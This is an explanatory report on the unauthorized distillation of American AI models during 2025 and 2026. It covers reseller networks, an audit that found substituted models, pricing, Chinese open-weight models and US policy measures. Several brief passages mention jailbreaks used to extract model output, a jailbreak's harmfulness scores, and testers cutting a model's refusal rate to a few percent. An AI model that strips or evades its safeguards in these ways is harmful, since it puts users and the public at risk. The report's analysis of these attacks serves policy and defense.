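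Most of this loss happened before the autumn of 2026. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, so the new defenses mainly closed ways around an existing restriction. They also make it harder for customers to get more detail by questioning the model, because a sincere request to audit its reasoning can look like an attempt to extract it. OpenAI still shows summaries and argues that releasing full traces in large numbers would transfer skills far beyond the original task. Its experiment gives that argument some support but does not show whether a summary is detailed enough to catch an agent going wrong. One compromise would be to give verified customers full traces for sensitive work, as the trusted-access programs do with cybersecurity abilities.

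Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At an illustrative average of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $5 million. Anthropic might not have collected all of that money, because resellers also used stolen payment cards.

### Why copying may move elsewhere

Anthropic acknowledged that its defenses could achieve nothing if distillers moved to a less protected model. Moving is easy because reseller networks often carry several companies' models. Suppose a developer collects 10 million traces from each of three providers, and one provider then cuts the number taken from it by 99%. If the developer does nothing, its total falls from 30 million to 20.1 million. If it sends the blocked requests to the other two providers, it can still collect nearly 30 million, even though the first provider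 would truthfully report a 99% reduction.

That data might be lower in quality. If the protected model is much better at a particular skill, competitors' traces are a poor substitute, so the defense still protects the provider's lead in that skill. It protects very little when several models are about equally good. Distillers can also get full traces from open-weight reasoning models such as R1, which changes to an American company's API don't affect.

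Anthropic said it published its methods partly so that other developers, cloud platforms and companies that host models for others would adopt similar defenses. OpenAI advised developers to check answers and tool requests for leaked reasoning, and to repeat old attacks whenever they update their defenses. It also recommended that partners agree on common standards for punishing violations. Both companies share information about distillers with other providers. But as Anthropic pointed out, defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing saves money and may gain the customers its competitors turn away.

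## 2025 and 2026: prices, discounts and country lists

Distillers can move between providers partly because the providers compete for customers. American AI companies cut prices, gave away credits and sold flat-rate plans for ordinary commercial reasons, but these offers also made copying cheaper and let resellers profit. As a side effect of the companies' country lists, people in excluded places turned to resellers or to Chinese models that anyone could download.

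### What a discount is worth to a copier

A free credit costs a provider little if the person who gets it becomes a paying customer, but someone who opens many accounts can collect it many times. Suppose a provider gives every new startup $100 of credit. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, that buys 5 million tokens, or 1,250 answers of 4,000 tokens each, ignoring the cost of the prompts. Someone who invented a thousand startups could get 1.25 million answers for only the cost of setting up the accounts. This is presumably why fraudsters favored education and startup accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on these accounts in February 2026.

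Copiers can also use the discounts for work that isn't urgent. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests for GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% off for a wait of up to eight hours.

Flat-rate subscriptions offer the largest potential discount. Take a plan that costs $200 a month, as OpenAI's Pro plan did in mid-2026, and compare it with buying the same output from GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million tokens:

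| Output tokens used in a month | Cost by the token | Price per million on the $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $40 | $200 |
| 5 million | $200 | $40 |
| 20 million | $800 | $10 |
| 50 million | $2,000 | $4 |

The plan breaks even at 5 million tokens, or about 40 answers a day of 4,000 tokens each. Light users pay more than they would by the token, and their fees help cover the cost of heavy users. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, noted that ChatGPT plans included GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge. OpenAI restrains heavy use with five-hour and weekly limits, and the number of tokens allowed depends on the plan and the model.

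Suppose the limits allow 20 million tokens a month. A reseller could buy the plan for $200, sell the tokens at half the official price and take in $400. A distiller who wanted 4 billion tokens could get them from 200 such plans for $40,000, instead of $160,000 at the official price. The provider priced the plan assuming that most subscribers would use much less than the maximum, but a reseller uses every account up to its limit.

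Providers can remove the reseller's margin by charging subscribers for what they use. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5 from June 23, 2026, when use on its flat plans would start drawing on credits at the normal token rates, according to Apidog's *Claude Fable 5 pricing*. But honest subscribers then lose the predictable bill that made the plan attractive.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

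*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the CISPA security center in Germany and the University of Waterloo, is the first audit of resold access. The team looked for services that sold well-known models in restricted regions without disclosing where their access came from. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

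The team then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. It bought access to eight models from each, 24 combinations in all, and compared them with the official versions. In the main test, a form of fingerprinting, the team sent each service a fixed set of questions and measured how closely the replies resembled those of known models.

Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three gave replies that were unusually far from the official model's. The failures were of different kinds:

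| What the buyer ordered | What the replies most resembled | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, another small Chinese model | 1 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | DeepSeek's ordinary chat model | 2 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | An older version, or a small Google model | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
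| GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini | A larger OpenAI model | 2 |

In the last four cases the buyer apparently got a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so a service that failed was not necessarily cheating its customers. The fingerprint matches are also only probable. In tests on services the team had set up itself, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven failures.

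Judging by their fingerprints, all three resellers seemed to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's score on a set of medical licensing questions fell from about 84% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The drop was almost identical at all three, so a shared supplier or software fault might also explain it.

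Resold access sometimes cost as much as official access, or more. One service sold what appeared to be GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 at the official price, and charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Higher prices did not predict better accuracy, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest link. Some buyers were evidently paying to get around a country block or a payment barrier, and had no easy way to check what they got.

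Distillers who use resellers run the same risk. A developer who orders a million answers from GPT-5 may end up training on the output of a small model that it could have downloaded for free. The audit did not cover Claude. Developers can test their suppliers. *KBF* (2026) describes a check in which the buyer asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the replies with the official ones, including the mistakes, because two copies of a model tend to get the same things wrong. Checking a supplier of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. In simulations, the method detected 95% of resellers that swapped in another model for only 15% of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what share of the traffic a reseller has diverted. Such tools protect honest buyers but also make the resale market more useful to distillers.

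### American prices fall

American companies cut their prices repeatedly in the second half of 2026. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, half the price of the models they replaced. On November 9 Anthropic reduced its top price from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

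According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, 20% less per token than its predecessor, but Anthropic estimated that typical customers would save 40%. Using 25% fewer tokens for the same work would account for the difference, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had lower introductory rates, due to rise to the same $4 and $20 on December 1.

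A price cut lowers costs for distillers as well as customers. Four billion output tokens from Anthropic's best public model cost $200,000 in October and $160,000 after the November cut. A company that kept prices high to deter copying would lose sales to its American competitors, and probably to Chinese ones.

### What an open-weight model costs

Chinese companies sell access to their models too, often at very low rates. When DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek's price was only one option, because any hosting company could run R1 and set its own. A business can also run a downloaded model itself and pay only for the computing, in which case

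$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly rent of the server}}{\text{tokens per second} \times 3{,}600} \times 1{,}000{,}000.$$

For example, a server that rents for $24 an hour and generates 2,500 tokens a second across all its users produces 9 million tokens an hour. That works out to $2.67 per million, about an eighth of Opus 5.5's output price. If the server is busy only a tenth of the time, the cost rises to almost $27 per million, which is more than Opus's price. Running one's own model therefore suits companies with a lot of steady work, and a small firm may do better with an API.

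Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost as little as $0.50 per million output tokens, so price alone can't explain why American companies choose Chinese models. Customers can't download either model, retrain it freely or keep it after the provider retires it.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists low training costs as one reason the developers can afford to give their models away, and names distillation as one of the techniques that keep those costs low. It cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 and compares it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies reportedly spend. The comparison exaggerates the gap because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the base model. Still, distillation could plausibly lower prices, since a developer that spends less to reach a given level of capability has less to recover from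 its customers.

### American companies that run Chinese models

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap". The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) also reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved a company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2, citing its performance. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, switched to the newer Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks within days of its release and found it "snappier".

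On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the most detailed account of this use so far. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had spent seven months examining Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarized what the companies told them:

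- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, its main in-house model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognized it.

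Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. This kind of adoption therefore gives Moonshot and Alibaba influence but not necessarily revenue, and sales figures would not reflect it. The chairs relied on other measures. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model library, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a crude measure, because one company may download a model once and use it for years while another downloads it again for every test. The committees also picked the three companies as examples, so we can't infer from them what share of American business depends on Chinese models.

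The chairs compared the trend with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. DoorDash's evidence only partly fits the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Composer 2 illustrates a different difficulty, that customers may not know a product uses a Chinese model.

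In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs also acknowledged that Chinese models can offer companies lower costs and more customization. Their November release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), described the danger as a forced choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report recommended an American open-weight program and limits on government use of the Chinese models.

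### American open-weight models

Several American companies were already trying to fill the gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released an open-weight model meant to be customized. In 2025 the startup had offered a tool for customizing other developers' models, including eight versions of Qwen.

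Nvidia was expanding Nemotron, its own family of open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released a programming model called Beam in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which keeps its running costs down. Nvidia can afford to support free models because people need chips to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to their models, so a good free model takes sales from them wherever it comes from.

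### Who the country lists leave out

Mainland China is missing from the supported-region lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not serve Russia or Iran.

The companies differ more in the rules they add to the list. Of the three, only Anthropic has announced a general ban on companies based on their ownership, which excludes the overseas branches of majority-Chinese-owned businesses. If an account appears to be operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can also require proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries.

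These rules apply to everyone in a country, including the majority who have nothing to do with training AI models. A student in Tehran or a translator in Moscow faces the same restrictions as someone distilling a model without permission. But the developers with the most to gain from copying can pay for thousands of accounts in other people's names, as Alibaba allegedly did.

Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that called commercial models through an API in papers from two major AI conferences held in 2024, and 21 of those projects used a reseller. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers they eventually collected worked in places with restricted access, such as China. If a reseller substituted another model, the paper reports results for a model the researchers never tested, and readers elsewhere can't reproduce them.

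The same problem affects safety research. The team tested one technique for tricking Gemini 2.5 Flash into giving harmful answers, and measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. The team suggested that providers offer academic access compatible with export controls, and that co-authors in supported countries run the queries.

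### Protecting a lead or giving away a market

Supporters of restriction point out that American companies spend billions on computing for research and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security argued that a Chinese developer that copies a model's abilities and gives away the result is subsidizing the world's AI users at the American company's expense. Supporters also worry about military use. The House investigators found a Chinese military tender from July 2026 that required a cyber training facility to use DeepSeek. Supporters therefore consider sales to Chinese customers worth much less than the advantage those sales might give away.

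Opponents reply that customers who can't get American models, or can't rely on them, will build on Chinese ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in *Two Loops* that chip controls target the training of advanced models and are poorly suited to stopping China's gains from using cheap open models. Factories and logistics networks that use these models produce data that developers then use to improve the models. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported that Chinese models dominated worldwide usage rankings on two popular platforms, Hugging Face and OpenRouter.

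The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Even if American companies wanted to operate in China, they would have to meet Beijing's own requirements for AI services. They already sell their models in most other countries, and abolishing the country lists would not make Claude cheaper in Brazil or let an Indian bank run it on its own servers. Chinese models' success in those countries is due more to their price and the control they give users than to the lists.

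The argument about reliability is stronger. The US government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 showed that a hospital in a friendly country could lose access to a hosted American model overnight through no fault of its own. If the hospital had been running a downloaded copy of Qwen, neither the US government nor Alibaba could have switched that copy off.

That assurance covers only the version already downloaded. A customer could keep it indefinitely, but it could fall behind newer models. The House report noted that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing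 still allowed the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.

Open weights also help criminals, because a provider can ban an attacker from a hosted model but nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. According to the House report, an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Testers also cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

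### Washington's program to sell American AI abroad

The American government is also trying to win these markets. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which aimed to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on systems from rival powers. It required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days and invite groups of companies to propose export packages. Each package had to include chips and data-center equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The companies also had to name the countries they wanted to sell to. The government would support the packages it chose with diplomacy and with financing such as loans and guarantees.

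The order required these packages to comply with export controls, so in principle the United States could sell to friendly countries while denying rivals. The two policies are harder to combine in practice because a buyer of a complete package depends on American suppliers for years. The more of its public services a country runs on the package, the more it could lose from an order like the one in June, which made no exception for allies. The Commerce Department sent that order and is also in charge of promoting American AI to foreign governments.

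Providers' own rules can also limit what the program achieves. A state-backed data center in Southeast Asia might buy American chips and models through the program, then find that some of its biggest local customers can't use Claude because they are majority-owned by Chinese companies. It could offer them Qwen on the same machines. Nvidia would still have sold the chips, but the program would not have replaced the Chinese model for those customers.

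Including American open-weight models in the packages would address buyers' fear of being cut off, since they would hold the weights. But it would also give up the control that hosting provides, and anyone, including a Chinese developer, could study and build on the models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans nonetheless wanted Trump to back low-cost American models, because they saw China's growing dominance as a threat to economic security.

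## April to December 2026: what governments and industry bodies did

Before April 2026, the companies had fought unauthorized distillation mostly on their own, with account bans and public accusations. Then the White House, Congress and an industry group began to address it too, while the Chinese government defended the practice and drafted its own export controls. These efforts mostly produced warnings, drafts and bills. The main new American rule in force by December restricts chips in overseas data centers and doesn't cover a model's answers.

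| Measure | What it covers | Legal force | Latest step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Foreign distillation campaigns | Directs agencies, sets no penalties | Issued April 23 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Foreign distillers and resellers | Bill | House committee approved it April 22 |
| Entity List | Exports to named organizations | Binding once a company is listed | No listings over distillation by mid-October |
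| Commerce rule on remote access | Chips in overseas data centers serving Chinese companies | Binding | In force November 19 |
| House bill on remote access | Use of controlled chips through the cloud | Bill | House had passed it by mid-November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Chinese models in federal agencies | Bill | Introduced October 1 |
| Senate defense bill, section 1651 | Chinese models and their derivatives at the Pentagon | Bill | Still a proposal in mid-October |
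| China's draft export controls | 23 AI technologies | Draft, with advance registration | Published October 16 |

### Sharing warnings between competitors

Because distillers can move between providers, each company sees only its own part of a campaign. In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. A Chinese critique, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), noted that the Forum's original purpose was safety research and that catching distillers was not part of its public agenda. Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, thought such alliances might increasingly replace broad releases of new models.

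The sharing is voluntary, and antitrust law limits it. Competitors can use shared information to fix prices or shut out a rival, so company lawyers are cautious. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cited Bloomberg's finding that the three companies were sharing little because they weren't sure what the existing guidance allowed. The article argued that a court would probably accept narrow exchanges about account fraud under the "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers would have to analyze each exchange separately, which is slow when attackers change accounts within hours.

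If OpenAI tells Anthropic that 4,000 accounts share a prompt template and servers, and Anthropic checks its own logs and decides for itself what to do, this looks like ordinary security work. If the companies agreed on which countries to serve or how much reasoning to show, they would be setting the terms of competition together. The cases in between are hard because the suspected distillers are also competitors. If a shared warning leads all three providers to cut off Moonshot, the effect on Moonshot is the same as that of a joint boycott, whatever the reason.

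Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. That law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Law Reform Institute, where the *Just Security* author works, has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation, to be followed by a statute.

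A statement of that kind would help the Forum's members but not the smaller providers, cloud platforms and routing services that distillers may turn to next. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, therefore proposed a defense framework led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework would set minimum standards for controlling access and detecting distillation, and give more companies a confidential way to share information.

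### The White House memorandum

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to copy American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026).

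Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would tell AI companies what it knew about the distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. According to the memorandum, distilled models don't fully match the originals but can perform about as well on selected benchmarks at a lower cost, and distillers can remove a model's safety protections.

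Kratsios was careful to protect ordinary distillation, which many American developers of open models use. But the memorandum said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" built through malicious exploitation, according to MeriTalk. That position could be awkward for the American companies that had built products on Qwen and Kimi.

The memorandum directs agencies but doesn't make distillation an offense or require anything of AI companies. Its promise to "explore" measures doesn't commit the government to adopting any. In mid-October, Zhou found that the executive branch had still not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. By then, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had suggested that the companies' own defenses might make government intervention less urgent.

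### Warnings to Beijing, and a blacklist on hold

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In July, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft, AsiaOne reported, citing people familiar with the talks. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it involved such theft, but made no concrete commitments. A firm promise on those terms would have meant little, because the two sides disagree about whether distillation is intellectual-property theft.

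On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. A government memorandum less than five months earlier had named nobody. The government still hadn't penalized any of the six for distillation.

The most obvious penalty was being added to the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments decides whom to add. In 2025, it approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The administration didn't add them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee made its decision before the large campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026, so those campaigns were not the reason for it.

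*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) recounted a Reuters investigation which reported that the US government had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and CXMT. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the list had gained no entries since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded by urging Washington to stop politicizing trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

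Lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle. IAPS explained that the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. This is much easier to establish than proving in court what a student model was trained on.

A listing would also do less than is commonly thought. Exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including for their operations abroad, a requirement the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance dated May 31. For a company like DeepSeek, a listing would add a license requirement for other American goods, software and technology. It would probably also make cloud companies and chip distributors warier of doing business with the company. But it wouldn't stop anyone from buying Claude's answers through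 a reseller.

### A bill to name and sanction distillers

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 8283, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican representatives, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced it on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). At that point neither chamber had passed it. Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. The details below come from the text as introduced.

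The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model. The person must also do at least one of three things: get around an access control, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the output. A foreign company that signs up honestly and pays its bill, but trains on the output in breach of such terms, has therefore committed an attack. The provider largely decides what counts, because the same conduct would not be an attack if its contract didn't forbid training.

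Officials could infer a user's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and pattern of requests, a focus on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar signs in its reports, but ordinary testing of a competitor's model could equally produce them.

The bill also covers resellers. It defines a foreign "fraudulent account network provider" as one that knowingly helps people in countries of concern reach models that are closed to them under the model provider's location rules. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location to support free expression, which would protect an ordinary VPN.

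China and Russia are countries of concern under the bill, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. A French startup that trained a model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could therefore be listed. An American company such as Elon Musk's xAI could not be listed for distilling OpenAI's models, because it isn't foreign.

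If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks and who had run account networks. A report to Congress would be due 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The State Department would publish the attackers' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could then choose to freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

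The Entity List provision requires the interagency committee to vote within 210 days of enactment on companies that carried out attacks after the first assessment was complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only companies that carried out attacks in the next 30 days would be certain to get a vote. The requirement would probably not cover the campaigns of 2026, although the president could still sanction the companies behind them.

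FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it would close a way around the chip controls. Just Security also supported it, and saw the president's discretion as an advantage because the government could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped. But the government can already list companies and has chosen not to, and using a new optional power would depend on the same political judgment about relations with Beijing.

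*Just Security* expected full sanctions to disrupt some American businesses' payments, hosting and licensing arrangements, and to raise difficult questions for companies that had built products on Chinese open-weight models. If the government sanctioned Alibaba, for example, Airbnb would need to know whether it could keep running a copy of Qwen that it had already downloaded for free. The article suggested transition periods and general licenses, which permit a category of transactions in advance.

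### Chips in other countries' data centers

Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips can rent access to them abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) described one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which sells Chinese companies computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that existing controls applied to physical exports and let China reach American technology through the cloud. His bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House.

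American policy on the chips themselves, by contrast, had recently loosened. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a license to sell some fairly advanced chips to China, with conditions that included checks on remote users.

The Commerce Department issued its own remote-access rule in mid-November, without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

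The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing to restricted customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires a license if a data center starts serving such customers after buying its chips. Centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

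Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its score about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

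$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips.}$$

The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one, so a supplier can't avoid it by putting 500 chips in each of two linked buildings.

A cluster just under the limit could still be useful. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, which pays for 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. A cluster of 750 chips of similar speed could supply that in about eight days. The base model cost about $6 million, or 3 million chip-hours at the same rent, which would take the same cluster more than five months. The rule therefore hinders training a new base model more than improving an existing one with distilled answers, though the largest Chinese models now need much more computing for both.

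The government will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data center operator may find it hard to tell what a large customer is doing with them. Operators also have to investigate who ultimately owns their customers, the same problem Anthropic had with its ownership rule in 2025. The rule applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't obviously cover a data center in the United States that rents computing to a Chinese company. This is one reason Lawler's bill might still matter.

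Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Sales to American-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller files certain reports. An exporter therefore needs a license to supply a Malaysian company building a data center for Malaysian hospitals, but can supply an American competitor in Malaysia without one by filing the reports. This difference is in tension with Washington's program to promote American AI abroad.

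The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion rule, including its export classification for the weights of closed models. The government can still restrict a model under other powers, as it did with Fable in June.

Anyone can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster called some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data-center deals "contestable", so companies may dispute past arrangements as well as future ones. Within a week, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gave the first reports of the rule's effect on Chinese developers.

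In the Senate, other bills would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been lobbying for tighter controls. The company's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July that virtually every leading Chinese laboratory was distilling American models.

### Chinese models in government

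Some proposals in Congress address models that distillation may have helped produce. The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", according to Zhou. Agencies would have to remove such models from their systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The ban would also cover software built on the models, so an American company that based an accounting program on Qwen couldn't sell it to the Treasury.

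Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defense bill for 2027 applies only to the Defense Department, but it covers more kinds of model. It lists ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Huawei, and would also ban "derivative models". Zhou describes a derivative as a model whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted one, through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) or merging (combining several models' weights).

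The clause is meant to stop a supplier from renaming a Chinese model or changing it slightly. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, and neither would affect private companies that don't sell to the government. But a business that hopes to win federal contracts might avoid Chinese models in all its products, since maintaining two versions is expensive.

### Why derivation is hard to prove

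An inspector who has both models' weights can often detect fine-tuning. Let $W$ be a table of weights from the original model and $W'$ the matching table from the suspect. Their similarity is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,W'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

Tables from two separately trained models would normally score near 0. A fine-tuned copy scores close to 1 because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. Quantization doesn't lower the score much either. A determined supplier could hide the match by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. A careful inspector could check for that too.

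Distillation leaves nothing to compare in this way, because the student model starts with its own weights, may have a different number of layers, and learns only from text. An inspector would have to rely on similarities in the two models' answers, such as shared mistakes or phrasing. These are weak evidence because the web now contains so much AI-generated text that a developer can train on another model's answers unintentionally, as DeepSeek said it had with OpenAI's.

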